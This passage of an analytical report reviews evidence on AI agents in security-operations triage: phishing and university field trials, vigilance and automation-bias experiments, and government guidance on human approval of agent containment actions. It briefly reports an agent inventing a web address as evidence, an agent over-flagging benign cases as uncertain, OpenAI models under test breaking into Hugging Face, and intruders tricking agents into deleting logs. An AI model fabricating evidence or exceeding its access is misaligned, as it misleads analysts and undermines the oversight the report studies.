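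The 25.9% saving for novices is also based on an estimate rather than a direct comparison of finishing times. Edelman and colleagues estimated how long novices without Copilot would have needed to match the Copilot group's accuracy, and compared that with the Copilot group's time. The actual difference in finishing times was only about five minutes, because many novices without Copilot gave up and guessed. Novices with Copilot believed it had saved them 38 minutes, so managers who ask staff how much time a new tool saves are likely to get some overestimates.

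These trials used versions of Copilot from 2023 and early 2024. Later versions may well be more accurate, but the trials can't show whether professionals now gain more from them.

### An agent that closes what it judges harmless

Microsoft researchers have since studied live operations in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024) and *Generative AI in Live Operations* (2025). *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) cites both for "associated improvements in live operational metrics". An association is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, because centres that adopt a new tool early may be improving for other reasons.

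Bono's study is a randomised trial of an agent that sorts emails that employees report as suspicious. The agent closes those it classifies as harmless, so analysts read only the ones it flags. Analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it.

Bono asked 167 outside security analysts to sort 25 emails each, including those the agent had judged harmless. He then calculated how they would have done if they had read only the flagged emails, which none of them did in the trial. He attributes 83% of the gain to leaving the other emails unread and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations.

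The gain of 6.5 also depends on the agent being perfect. The agent made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, but Microsoft's internal tests on larger samples put both its precision and its recall at about 80%, so about one in five of the emails it flags is harmless, and it misses about one in five malicious ones. With that accuracy, the gain falls to 5.0, and if 20% of emails are malicious instead of 12%, it falls to 3.1, which would still be a large saving.

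Bono planted mistakes to see how analysts handled them. He gave some malicious emails a verdict of harmless, with a plausible explanation adapted from a similar harmless email, and did the reverse for some harmless emails. Each analyst's queue contained one mistake of each kind.

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the malicious email that the agent had cleared | 17% | 46% |
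| Accepted the harmless email that the agent had flagged | 48% | 54% |
| Minutes to sort all 25 emails | 56.9 | 50.5 |

Only the first difference is too large to put down to chance. The agent therefore saved little or no time when analysts still read everything, although they spent more of their time on malicious emails. The published table gives the times in seconds, but the numbers are consistent only if they are in minutes.

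Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict were nearly three times as likely to miss the attack. The order of the emails may explain some of this, since the wrongly cleared email always came after the five flagged ones. The analysts also knew that the agent's harmless verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so they had some reason to trust them.

Bono concludes that there is little benefit in having analysts read the emails the agent has cleared, because they mostly agree with it. But 54% of those who read the wrongly cleared email recognised it as malicious. By the trial's figures, analysts working with an 80%-accurate agent would find about 81% of malicious emails if they read everything, but only 70% if they read just the flagged ones. Analysts without the agent found 79%. Bono reports no significant difference between that 79% and the 70%, but the trial was too small to rule out a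 real loss.

If 12% of emails are malicious and each cleared email takes 1.8 minutes to check, the extra reading would take analysts roughly two hours for every additional attack they found. A company that receives mostly crude scams may reasonably decide against it. A foreign ministry that expects carefully targeted emails might consider the time well spent, and could also try hiding the agent's verdict until the analyst has reached their own.

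### Four months with an agent at a university

The most recent field study, *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026), followed an agent in a large university's operations centre. Two of the researchers joined the centre as tier 1 analysts, built the agent around the work they were doing, and later offered it to their more experienced colleagues. Six analysts used it on 108 cases between late April and the end of July 2026, and three of them handled 100 of those cases.

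For an alert about a suspicious outside address, the agent checks the address against threat databases and searches the SIEM for the address on the university network that contacted it. It then looks up which device was using that internal address at the time and who had registered the device. Each search depends on the result of the one before, so analysts had spent much of their shifts copying values from one screen to another. The agent can read these systems but not change them. It then drafts a report in the centre's usual format, which an analyst edits before closing the case.

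Analysts used some or all of the agent's text in 91% of cases, but their verdict matched the agent's in only 67%. They deleted the agent's recommended action in about a third of cases.

Most of the disagreement came from the agent's caution. It called 40 cases uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 were alerts about a service that lets people reach their own computers from outside the network. Analysts knew that students often set up this service, but the agent couldn't look that up. A newer model would have the same problem without that information.

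In seven cases the agent labelled an alert malicious and the analyst closed it as harmless. Banstola and colleagues consider only one a clear mistake by the agent, which mistook malware named in an alert's background notes for malware on the computer. They regard the other six as judgement calls. In four of those, the firewall had already blocked the traffic, so there had probably been an attempted attack but nothing to contain.

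Analysts ran only three cases through the agent in its first four weeks, partly because they had to repeat its searches to make sure it hadn't made up the results. The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page the agent consulted. The model writes the report but can't produce the screenshots, so analysts can check its claims against them at a glance. Over the next nine weeks, analysts used the agent on 105 cases. Other changes were made too, but the researchers saw analysts' attitudes shift soon after the screenshots were added. Analysts can use a screenshot to confirm what a search found, but not to tell whether the agent should have searched somewhere else.

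The effect on speed is uncertain. With the agent, one of the three main users typically closed a case in 9.9 minutes, having estimated 10 to 20 minutes by hand. Another took 7.6 minutes, having estimated about 15. The third took 20.6 minutes, having estimated 8 for routine cases and 20 to 30 for complex ones. Banstola and colleagues put the saving at 30% to 50%, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates, and Microsoft's novices got such estimates badly wrong. Analysts also chose which cases to give the agent and may have chosen easy ones. However, the recorded times include interruptions, which makes the agent look slower than it was.

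There is even less evidence about correctness. Nobody independently reinvestigated the cases to look for attacks that both the agent and the analyst had missed. The researchers found one invented piece of evidence, a web address that appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. An analyst caught it by asking where it had come from. Banstola and colleagues see this as a sign of continued vigilance. It is some evidence of that, but analysts sent the agent a follow-up message in only 17 of the 108 cases. By the last two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion," the researchers' name for the agent.

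The model ran on a single machine inside the centre. The agent sent some case details, such as external addresses, to external threat databases, but internal addresses, computer names and people's identities stayed on the university's network. A government department could in principle run a similar agent on a classified network once it had approval, but might have to give up the external lookups. Running the model on one machine also limits its size. The university mostly used one with 30 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers a model learns in training, and the leading commercial models of 2026 might have made fewer mistakes. The study can't show how many fewer, or whether analysts would have checked a better model less carefully.

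### Practitioners who expect missed attacks and adopt anyway

For *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations* (2026), Thurner and colleagues interviewed 25 practitioners from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. Participants included analysts, engineers, managers and staff who test defences by attacking them. Most rejected language models for core decisions such as detecting attacks and analysing incidents, preferring to use them for reports and summaries of threat intelligence. Thurner and colleagues report that earlier studies consistently found the same preference for assistance over autonomy.

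Practitioners worried more about missed attacks than false alarms. One security chief summed up the change as "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." They thought colleagues would come to trust a usually correct model and stop checking it, and a few admitted that they didn't always check its output themselves. A manager described how a team might skip one review because the tool had been working well, then skip more, until the model was making decisions that nobody had agreed to hand over.

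Many therefore wanted models to raise an alarm when uncertain. That would reduce missed attacks only if analysts had time to read the extra alerts. GPT-5-mini behaved much like this in the Norwegian experiment, which would have left every harmless alert in the queue.

Practitioners disagreed more about containment. One analyst considered automated action too risky. Another thought delay was worse, because an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. The security chief of a company with more than 150,000 employees was already using a language model on "impossible traveller" alerts, which fire when one account signs in from two distant places within an implausibly short time. This is close to the 03:00 case, but the interview includes no error rate.

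Participants often blamed mistakes on missing information about their own organisation. At one centre, a model kept flagging the nightly backups as possible data theft because of their size, encryption and timing. The university's agent had a similar problem with students' connections, which makes the participants' explanation more convincing. Some participants also believed that language models would always fail against new methods used by state attackers. The interviews can't test that belief, and those from early 2025 concern models that have since improved considerably.

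Despite these doubts, many participants were keen to adopt language models because they felt they had to keep up with competitors and attackers. All 25 had already used such models, and the researchers asked them to sketch an ideal workflow built around one, so the sample probably leans towards enthusiasts. The published participant details don't identify government staff. Public agencies have no commercial competitors, though they face many of the same attackers.

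The practitioners were slower to adopt the safeguards they recommended. Nearly all mentioned connecting the model to a store of the organisation's own documents and past cases, which it would search before answering, but only one said they had done it.

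## Controlled experiments on attention and automation bias

The staffing models treat an analyst's accuracy as a fixed number, and fieldwork hasn't shown how it changes over a shift. Laboratory experiments come closer to measuring that change. They show that people watching for rare signals start to miss them within half an hour, and that some people give up a correct answer when a machine contradicts it. But most of the participants were students, cadets or members of the public, so the experiments are a better guide to the kinds of mistakes analysts make than to how often a government centre should expect them.

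### Half an hour at a clock face

In the Second World War, British radar operators began to miss German submarines after half an hour. The psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem experimentally in 1948. Observers watched a pointer move round a blank clock face in small regular steps, and had to press a button at each of its occasional double steps. Their detections fell by 10% in the first 30 minutes of a two-hour test, according to Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense*.

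People get worse at detecting signals the longer they keep watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement and have replicated it many times. It usually sets in within 15 minutes, or in as little as eight when the task is demanding.

Guidetti and colleagues found only three laboratory tasks that imitate the work of network defenders, all connected with the US Air Force. In the first, 20 military and civilian cyber defenders completed four 40-minute sessions. They searched a stream of traffic for three suspicious addresses they had memorised and monitored a graph for the moment it crossed a red line. Their performance declined during each session. This experiment provides the most direct evidence from people who do such work for a government, but the sample was small and the task needed no training in cyber defence.

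Another task varied the pace and the rarity of signals. New traffic records appeared 8 or 16 times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of them were signals. By the end of the session, observers were detecting only 44% of signals when signals were rare and the pace was fast, compared with about 78% in the other three conditions. With signals at 20%, observers at the slow pace began well ahead of those at the fast pace but had lost all of that advantage by the end. A slower pace may therefore help an analyst only for a while.

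These results apply only loosely to tier 1 triage. The double step of the pointer that Mackworth's observers watched for was gone in a second, while an alert waits in the queue until someone opens it, so an analyst is more likely to misjudge an alert than to overlook it. But if she supervises an AI agent that closes alerts one after another, her work is much closer to that of Mackworth's observers, because a bad decision goes by unless she notices it.

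The laboratory sessions were also short. Guidetti and colleagues contrast them with the 10.5-hour days that other researchers recorded among active-duty cyber defenders, who had very few breaks. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* argues that many vigilance tasks are boring and involve little work, so their results may not apply to an office. Analysts may stay more attentive during an investigation that changes every few minutes than they would while watching a clock face.

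None of the three cyber tasks compared night work with day work, as Guidetti and colleagues describe them. The review suggests one possible reason analysts might cope better at night than expected, which is that computer monitors give off blue light. Blue light suppresses melatonin, a hormone that promotes sleep, and longer exposure has a stronger effect. This is an inference from research on light, and none of these studies measured the effect in analysts. A proper test would have the same people judge similar alerts at 15:00 and at 03:00, after one night on duty and again after several.

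### Attacks at 1%, 5% and 20%

People also miss more signals when signals are rare, even at the start of a session. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, tested this with email. Participants did simulated clerical work involving 300 messages that contained sensitive personal information. Attacks made up 1%, 5% or 20% of each participant's messages and were significantly more likely to succeed at 1%.

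Each time the attack rate halved, accuracy fell by roughly the same amount. The lowest rate, 1%, is about the share of real alerts in the filtered queue of the earlier worked example. Removing 99.9% of harmless alerts instead of 99% leaves analysts far fewer alerts to read and raises the share of real ones to 9%. If the result applies to alerts, analysts would also be better at recognising an attack at that higher share.

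The evidence is thin at the 1% attack rate, the one that matters most, where each participant saw only three attacks. Kaspersky's *Phishing psychology* (2019), a blog post from a company that sells security training, gives the total sample as 33 students. If the groups were equal in size, the estimate for 1% would be based on 33 attack emails. Extending the curve to the 0.01% rate of an unfiltered alert stream would be unwise.

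Sawyer and Hancock describe a "prevalence paradox", in which automation that stops most attacks makes people more likely to miss the rest. A mail filter that blocks malicious messages has this effect, but a filter that removes harmless alerts has the opposite effect, because real alerts become more common in what remains. An AI agent could have either effect. If it closes routine false positives, attacks make up a larger share of the analyst's queue. If it also contains the obvious attacks by itself, the attacks left in the queue may be rarer and harder to recognise.

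An attacker could create the same conditions on purpose. Guidetti and colleagues describe "prevalence denial" attacks, in which an intruder floods a SIEM with harmless signals to wear down the analysts' attention. Shah's simulated attacker flooded a queue to use up staff time. A real attacker who did this might also benefit because analysts would expect each alert to be harmless.

### Impossible travel at two false-alarm rates

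*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) used "impossible traveller" alarms, much like the one in the 03:00 case. One showed the same user signing in from Seattle and Moscow within 1.75 hours. Each alarm also listed successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the probability that the user had a VPN, a service that can make a login appear to come from another country. The alarms came from a set of 73, based on real cases, that Roden and Layman (2020) describe in *Cry Wolf*.

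The 52 participants, mostly recruited through computing courses and mailing lists at the University of North Carolina Wilmington, played junior analysts. They had a playbook with typical travel times and a level of concern for each city, and they chose whether to escalate each alarm. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. No participant knew the false-alarm rate or received feedback. The researchers dropped one participant who failed an attention check, which left 25 people in the first group and 26 in the second.

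| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms escalated, mean | 78% | 69% |
| Real alarms escalated, median | 83% | 86% |
| Escalations that were correct, median | 80% | 33% |
| All alarms judged correctly, mean | 75% | 76% |
| Time per alarm, mean | 15.6 seconds | 21.4 seconds |

Layman and Roden conclude that a high false-alarm rate makes analysts less precise, because the share of correct escalations fell from 80% to 33%. But base rates alone would produce most of that fall. The published averages imply that people in both groups escalated roughly a quarter of the harmless alarms they saw. Someone who escalates 78% of real alarms and 25% of harmless ones will be right in 76% of escalations in the queue with few false alarms and 34% in the queue with many, without judging any individual alarm differently. The finding therefore isn't evidence that false alarms damaged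 anyone's judgement, but it matters for staffing because the tier 2 analysts who receive the escalations still have more wasted work.

If harmless alarms take longer to judge than real ones, a queue with more of them would be slower, but they would have to take about three times as long to account for all the extra time. Layman and Roden didn't compare how long each kind took. They suggest that people who saw few real alarms had less chance to learn what one looked like.

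The most important result for a government centre, the difference in real alarms escalated, remains uncertain. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and the median rose. But the mean fell by nine percentage points, and each person in the second group saw only seven real alarms, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. In the worked example, a nine-point drop would mean nearly one more attack missed each day if analysts read the whole filtered queue. Layman and Roden also note that Sawyer and Hancock found their effect only when 99% of messages were harmless, so 86% may not have been high enough to produce it. The task also took most people under 20 minutes, so it can't show how months of false alarms affect someone.

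### Omission and commission errors

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants, and it leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses something because the system didn't flag it. If an AI agent investigates the 03:00 login without checking the mailbox for forwarding rules, and the analyst doesn't check either, the official's mail may keep reaching the intruder after the analyst disables the account and resets the password. In a commission error, a person follows the system when it's wrong. For example, the agent reports that the official is travelling, and the analyst closes the alert although the calendar shows no trip.

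A more reliable system can make both errors more likely when it fails. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) quotes a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera on this effect. In the experiments they reviewed, people made significantly more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. A 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey had already treated complacency and automation bias together as problems of attention.

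Mistakes by a very accurate agent are rare, and people are bad at spotting rare signals. An analyst who has checked 200 verdicts and found them all correct also has less reason to check the next one.

A centre can miss fewer attacks with a more accurate agent even if analysts catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If an agent wrongly clears 20% of attacks and analysts catch 54% of those mistakes, the centre misses about 9% of attacks. If a better agent wrongly clears only 2% and analysts catch 10% of those, the centre misses 1.8%. The danger is that managers will rely on human review to catch the remaining 2% when it catches few of them.

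Microsoft's phishing trial is direct evidence of commission errors in security work, because analysts were much more likely to miss a malicious email that the agent had wrongly cleared. They were judging the kind of material that analysts see on the job, though they weren't on shift in a government centre. The largest experiments on automation bias in national security used aircraft instead of emails.

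### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's by comparing features such as the shape of the wing tips and tail. They first did five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit.

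In each of the next ten rounds, they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. Most then received advice from a supposed teammate, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could keep or change their answer. The survey described the teammate either as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested and trained. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right.

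Respondents changed their answers 23% of the time. With AI advice, the rate varied with their knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. It was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a form of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate what they understand. On their account, beginners distrust AI, people with some exposure trust it too much, and experts know when to question it.

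The curve may well exist, but it measures how often people changed their answers rather than automation bias. Half of the advice was correct, and a good user should change a wrong answer when given correct advice. The low rate among experts could mean that they resisted bad advice, ignored good advice or were right to begin with. The sample also included very few real experts. On an index from 0 to 1, three-quarters of the responses came from people who scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of roughly 9,000 respondents got full marks on both knowledge questions.

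Respondents also had little skill at the task. They got an average of 2.65 out of five practice rounds right, close to the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who can barely do a task has good reason to follow a teammate described as extensively tested. A tier 1 analyst with months of experience on one network is in a different position. The survey results suggest that skill matters, since people with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got every practice round wrong.

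### The West Point comparison

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They emailed 529 cadets in a compulsory international relations course, and 236 completed the survey for a small amount of course credit. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

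The study measured automation bias using only the five easier rounds, in which respondents could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer against a guide. In the harder rounds one feature was completely hidden, so nobody could have known whether the advice was wrong, and it would be unfair to count following it as bias.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds correct | 77% | 52% |
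| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate of following wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The predicted rates are about twice the raw ones, mainly because they cover only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, about half of the total. They also adjust for respondents' age, sex, practice scores, AI background and beliefs about AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

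Even these rates understate how often people abandoned a correct answer when the AI contradicted it, because they include cases where the first answer was already wrong and matched the AI's, so there was nothing to change. If first answers were right as often as in the practice rounds, cadets would have abandoned a correct answer about one time in ten when the AI contradicted it, and the public about one time in three. These are rough estimates, because the real rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds didn't.

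Kahn and colleagues suggest that West Point's training, including its teaching on AI, may explain the cadets' better performance, though they acknowledge that the study can't prove it. Their regression gives this explanation little support, because a stronger background in AI did not predict fewer errors among cadets and public together after controlling for group. Other differences, such as general military training, greater effort or more skill at identifying aircraft, may explain the cadets' results. The practice score should capture some of the difference in skill, but five rounds are a crude measure. The public sample also took the survey in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and came from nine countries instead of one.

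The cadets' task was also very different from an analyst's work. They made ten quick visual decisions about aircraft in a survey that typically took 12 minutes. Analysts judge logins and processes for hours, and can look for more evidence or ask a colleague. They also know their tools, while the cadets were new to an adviser that was wrong half the time, and were never told whether its advice had been right. The experiment therefore couldn't reproduce the problem Lyell and Coiera describe, in which people stop checking a system because it's nearly always correct. It couldn't test omission errors either, because respondents who received no advice had no chance to change their answers.

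The study shows that people given the same wrong advice can differ greatly in how often they follow it. A government centre shouldn't assume its analysts will be as careful as the cadets or as easily swayed as the public. It can test how often they follow wrong advice by planting a few wrong AI verdicts.

### Rejecting correct advice

Algorithm aversion, the opposite error, is rejecting a system's advice despite good evidence for relying on it, and it can do just as much harm. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

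They report that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias among both cadets and the public, at about 45% in each group. This figure is hard to accept because of how they counted it. They write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer, but the totals are too large for that. The 702 members of the public each had five easy rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, or about 1,560 rounds in all. The published total is 1,592, so it appears to include every round with AI advice, whether the AI agreed or disagreed.

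The study counts advice as followed only if the respondent switched to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept it would apparently count as having rejected correct advice. If all 718 cases among the public were genuine disagreements, people would have refused a correct answer about nine times in ten, which is hard to believe of people who had done little better than chance during practice. The true rate of aversion is probably much lower. It may also be lower among cadets than among the public, because cadets were probably right first time more often, so more of their 229 cases would be agreement.

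Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't show whether a person keeps an answer because they distrust the machine or because they're confident in their own judgement. The nine-country survey has the same problem. Its respondents with the least AI background changed their answers slightly less often than those in the middle, which is consistent with aversion but doesn't establish it.

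The survey also suggests that some apparent attitudes to machines are attitudes to advice in general. People changed their answers most often for a human when the adviser was well tested, but more often for an AI when the adviser was still in training. Cadets changed their answers about equally often for both, in 6.5% of rounds with AI advice and 6.1% with human advice. A centre worried about analysts deferring to software might also ask how readily they defer to a confident colleague.

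In triage, the harm from aversion depends on which verdict the analyst rejects. An analyst who ignores a correct "harmless" verdict and investigates anyway loses a few minutes, but one who dismisses a correct "malicious" verdict may leave an intruder in the official's mailbox. A centre could reasonably tolerate many rejected "harmless" verdicts and have a senior analyst review every rejected "malicious" one, since there should be few enough of these to check.

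### How well the remedies have been tested

One popular proposal is for analysts to reach their own verdict before they see the AI's. Participants in both aircraft experiments did this, and members of the public still followed wrong advice at a predicted rate of 18%, so deciding first doesn't remove the problem. It may reduce it, but we can't tell by how much because neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice first. Analysts in Microsoft's phishing trial could see the agent's verdict as they worked, but the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. A trial could measure the effect by showing the same agent's verdict to some analysts before they decide and to others afterwards.

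The practical objection is that analysts who have to judge everything first can't leave cleared emails unread, which is where most of the time saved in the phishing trial came from. A centre could apply the rule only to a random sample or to alerts about its most sensitive accounts.

Another proposal is to show how confident the system is. In experiments that Layman and Roden summarise, operators who were told that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time acted on it at roughly those rates. Matching the alarm's accuracy in this way is a poor strategy when they have no other evidence. If an alarm is right 75% of the time, someone who always acts on it will make the correct choice in 75% of cases, while someone who acts on it 75% of the time at random will be correct in only 62.5% (0.75² + 0.25²).

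People also respond to misleading information about an adviser. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Trusting the tested adviser more was reasonable, but it can't have helped the cadets much, because that adviser was right no more often than the untested one. An AI agent that attaches a confidence score of 0.9 to every verdict could influence analysts in the same way, so a centre should compare such scores with actual outcomes before displaying them.

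Using a simulation that assumed how analysts would behave, Chowdhury and Tanvir report that a badly designed confidence display makes analysts miss more attacks and that a well-designed one greatly reduces losses. Simulated analysts with the bad display escalated only alerts that scored at least 70%, while those with no confidence display escalated at 50%. A higher threshold can't catch more attacks and will usually catch fewer, whatever the display looks like. The good display also has a safety rule that escalates any alert with a probability between 45% and 55%, even if it is below the normal threshold, but that threshold is 9.09%, so the rule can never apply. The paper includes a plan for a study with real analysts, which would be far more informative.

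Explanations have a mixed record. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found designs worked best when they got people to engage critically with an answer and verify it independently. The review also found that explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. This fits the phishing trial, where analysts often accepted wrong verdicts that came with plausible explanations. But every wrong verdict in that trial came with an explanation, so it can't show whether the explanations made analysts more likely to accept them. The screenshots at the university's operations centre are a more promising approach because they give analysts evidence to check, although nobody tested them in a controlled experiment.

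Training has better experimental support when it gives people practice with real attacks. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues in which two groups trained on simulated alarms. In one group's training, 52% of the alarms were threats, and in the other's, 12% were. Both groups then judged the same alarms, 32% of which were threats. The group that had seen more threats in training caught more threats and raised fewer false alarms. Kaspersky, which sells simulated phishing as a service, draws a similar lesson for email and recommends running such simulations occasionally.

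A centre could do this with the seeded attacks it already needs for testing its filter. In the worked example, three analysts read 346 alerts a day, of which about three are real attacks. Fourteen seeded alerts a day would raise the share of attacks among the alerts they read from 1% to 5%. At ten minutes each, the seeded alerts would take about 2.3 hours a day, or 4% of the time the analysts spend on alerts. The analysts would then read fewer genuine alerts, so the practice would have to improve their recognition of attacks slightly to make up for the loss, for example from 80% to about 83.5%. Neither Dutt's experiment nor Sawyer and Hancock's can show whether it would. The seeded alerts would also have to be hard to tell from genuine ones, or analysts would only get better at recognising tests.

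Accountability is the hardest remedy to judge from these experiments, because none of them varied it. Layman and Roden rewarded their participants regardless of performance, and the cadets earned credit just for finishing. It is also unclear how blame would affect analysts. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action. An analyst who fears blame might therefore hesitate to disable a minister's account, since it would be obvious who had made a mistaken lockout, and might feel safer closing an alert that the agent has already called harmless. She might instead escalate everything. One of Layman and Roden's participants reported escalating many more alarms than seemed to deserve it "so that a threat would not go unnoticed", and some analysts at commercial providers told Alahmadi and colleagues that they felt pressure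 to do the same.

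## Which decisions official rules leave to people

Official guidance reserves high-impact actions for people but lets software take small, reversible steps that someone has approved in advance. Disabling an official's account at 03:00 could fit either description, so even a centre that reads the guidance closely may not know whether its software is allowed to do it. Closing alerts gets much less attention in the guidance, although wrongly closing one can leave an intruder in place for months.

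No single document covers every decision from closing an alert to striking back at an attacker. For everyday decisions, centres rely mostly on advice from national cyber agencies. The most serious decisions fall under older laws about who is in charge of a department, the response to a data breach or a military operation. Legislators wrote most of these laws without AI in mind.

### Advice on playbooks and on agents

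The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains how to automate parts of the response to an attack. A SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform runs a playbook, a fixed set of steps, whenever a particular kind of event occurs. The steps might quarantine a computer, block network traffic or revoke a user's credentials. Cyber agencies from eight other countries, including the US, the UK and Canada, co-signed the advice, according to IC News' *NSA and partners publish SIEM and SOAR implementation guidance*.

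A playbook saves time because it acts on judgements already made by the people who wrote and approved it, without waiting for an analyst. The agencies see this as a way to match attackers who automate their own work, but they warn that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and cut off legitimate users. They advise involving lawyers and software developers, as well as security staff, in deciding what to automate. They also consider these platforms unsuitable for most centres that have only just set up a SIEM or lack an experienced team. In a companion guide for executives, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) describes automated actions as a complement to human responders, not a replacement.

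An AI agent needs further rules because it chooses its own steps. The Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, which share intelligence) addressed agents in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). CISA (2026) announced the guidance on 1 May on behalf of the six agencies that wrote it. It covers agents in any kind of work, from procurement to customer support, and these recommendations bear most directly on containment:

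- A person approves any high-impact action before the agent carries it out.
- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in it.
- The organisation classifies the agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility.
- An agent that is uncertain stops and refers the matter to a person.
- The organisation decides in advance who is responsible for the agent's errors.

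The agencies give resetting a system and deleting critical records as examples of actions that need a checkpoint. They also want a person to review any request to delete logs, which would make it harder for an intruder to trick an agent into erasing evidence.

The agencies also advise using agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, that advice would rule out using an agent on the 03:00 alert, because investigating it means reading records about a senior official's email.

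The Australian Signals Directorate took a more permissive line the same month. Its *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) describes AI that triages alerts and, when several incidents happen together, runs several playbooks in parallel "at machine speed", while people oversee high-impact decisions. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) still recommended adoption in July, after OpenAI models under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. It called agents a potential "force multiplier" for defenders, but asked for human approval of sensitive actions and a way to halt an agent midway.

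*Opportunities for AI* contains two rules that conflict over whether AI may disable the official's account on its own. Under one, a human should approve "high impact or state-changing actions". The other allows autonomous actions if they are "narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible". Disabling one account changes its state, but is also narrow and reversible, and a department could approve it in advance. The most workable reading is that advance approval can satisfy the first rule for minor actions. Otherwise the second rule would allow almost no containment, since all containment changes something. A centre that adopts this reading should record it in writing before an incident.

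### CISA's notice of November 2026

CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks*, issued on 30 November 2026, covers tools that use language models to automate stages of an attack. CISA had responded to many incidents involving them at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. It found that attackers were relying on familiar methods and weaknesses, but working faster and targeting more organisations.

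Most of CISA's advice is familiar, such as exposing fewer systems to the internet and installing security updates promptly. Its advice on containment is a single sentence: "Designate authorized users to perform preapproved and tested containment actions during an incident."

If the department agrees before an attack that the night analyst may disable any account under set conditions, she doesn't have to find someone senior at 03:00 and persuade them. Testing matters too, because a rehearsal might show that disabling an account leaves the intruder's existing session open.

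CISA's notice doesn't mention containment by software alone, but this omission isn't a ban, since CISA also co-signed the 2025 advice on automated playbooks. The notice is advisory and only "urges" organisations to follow it, though the directive on security updates that it cites is binding on civilian agencies.

Zurier (2026) reports in *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* that the FBI promoted a six-step programme a day later, partly to help organisations respond faster. The UK's NCSC had published its own advice on 24 November. The agency expects AI-driven defence eventually to become the best answer to these attacks, but wants organisations to put basic security first while such defences mature, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*.

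### Laws behind the graver decisions

The body that runs a public service normally decides whether to take it offline. In the US, the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting its systems. It also allows the secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, to issue binding directives to civilian agencies, though not for national security systems. An operations centre can supply the evidence for such a directive but cannot issue one.

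Notifying victims is usually the duty of whoever holds their data. Under UK data protection law, an organisation that becomes aware of a breach that puts people at risk must report it to the regulator within 72 hours, and must also tell the people affected if the risk to them is high. Software that wrongly closes the alert about a breach can delay both steps, because the organisation doesn't yet know it has anything to report. Victims can wait a long time to be told. OpenAI told Australia about a breach by its agents 84 days afterwards, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by the co-founder of a security company.

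Publicly blaming another state for an attack is a foreign-policy decision for ministers or the White House, who rely on intelligence assessments. Analysts have even less authority to strike back. US law assigns military cyber operations to the defence secretary, who needs proper authorisation to conduct them. The Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't settle how much of a military cyber operation may be left to software.

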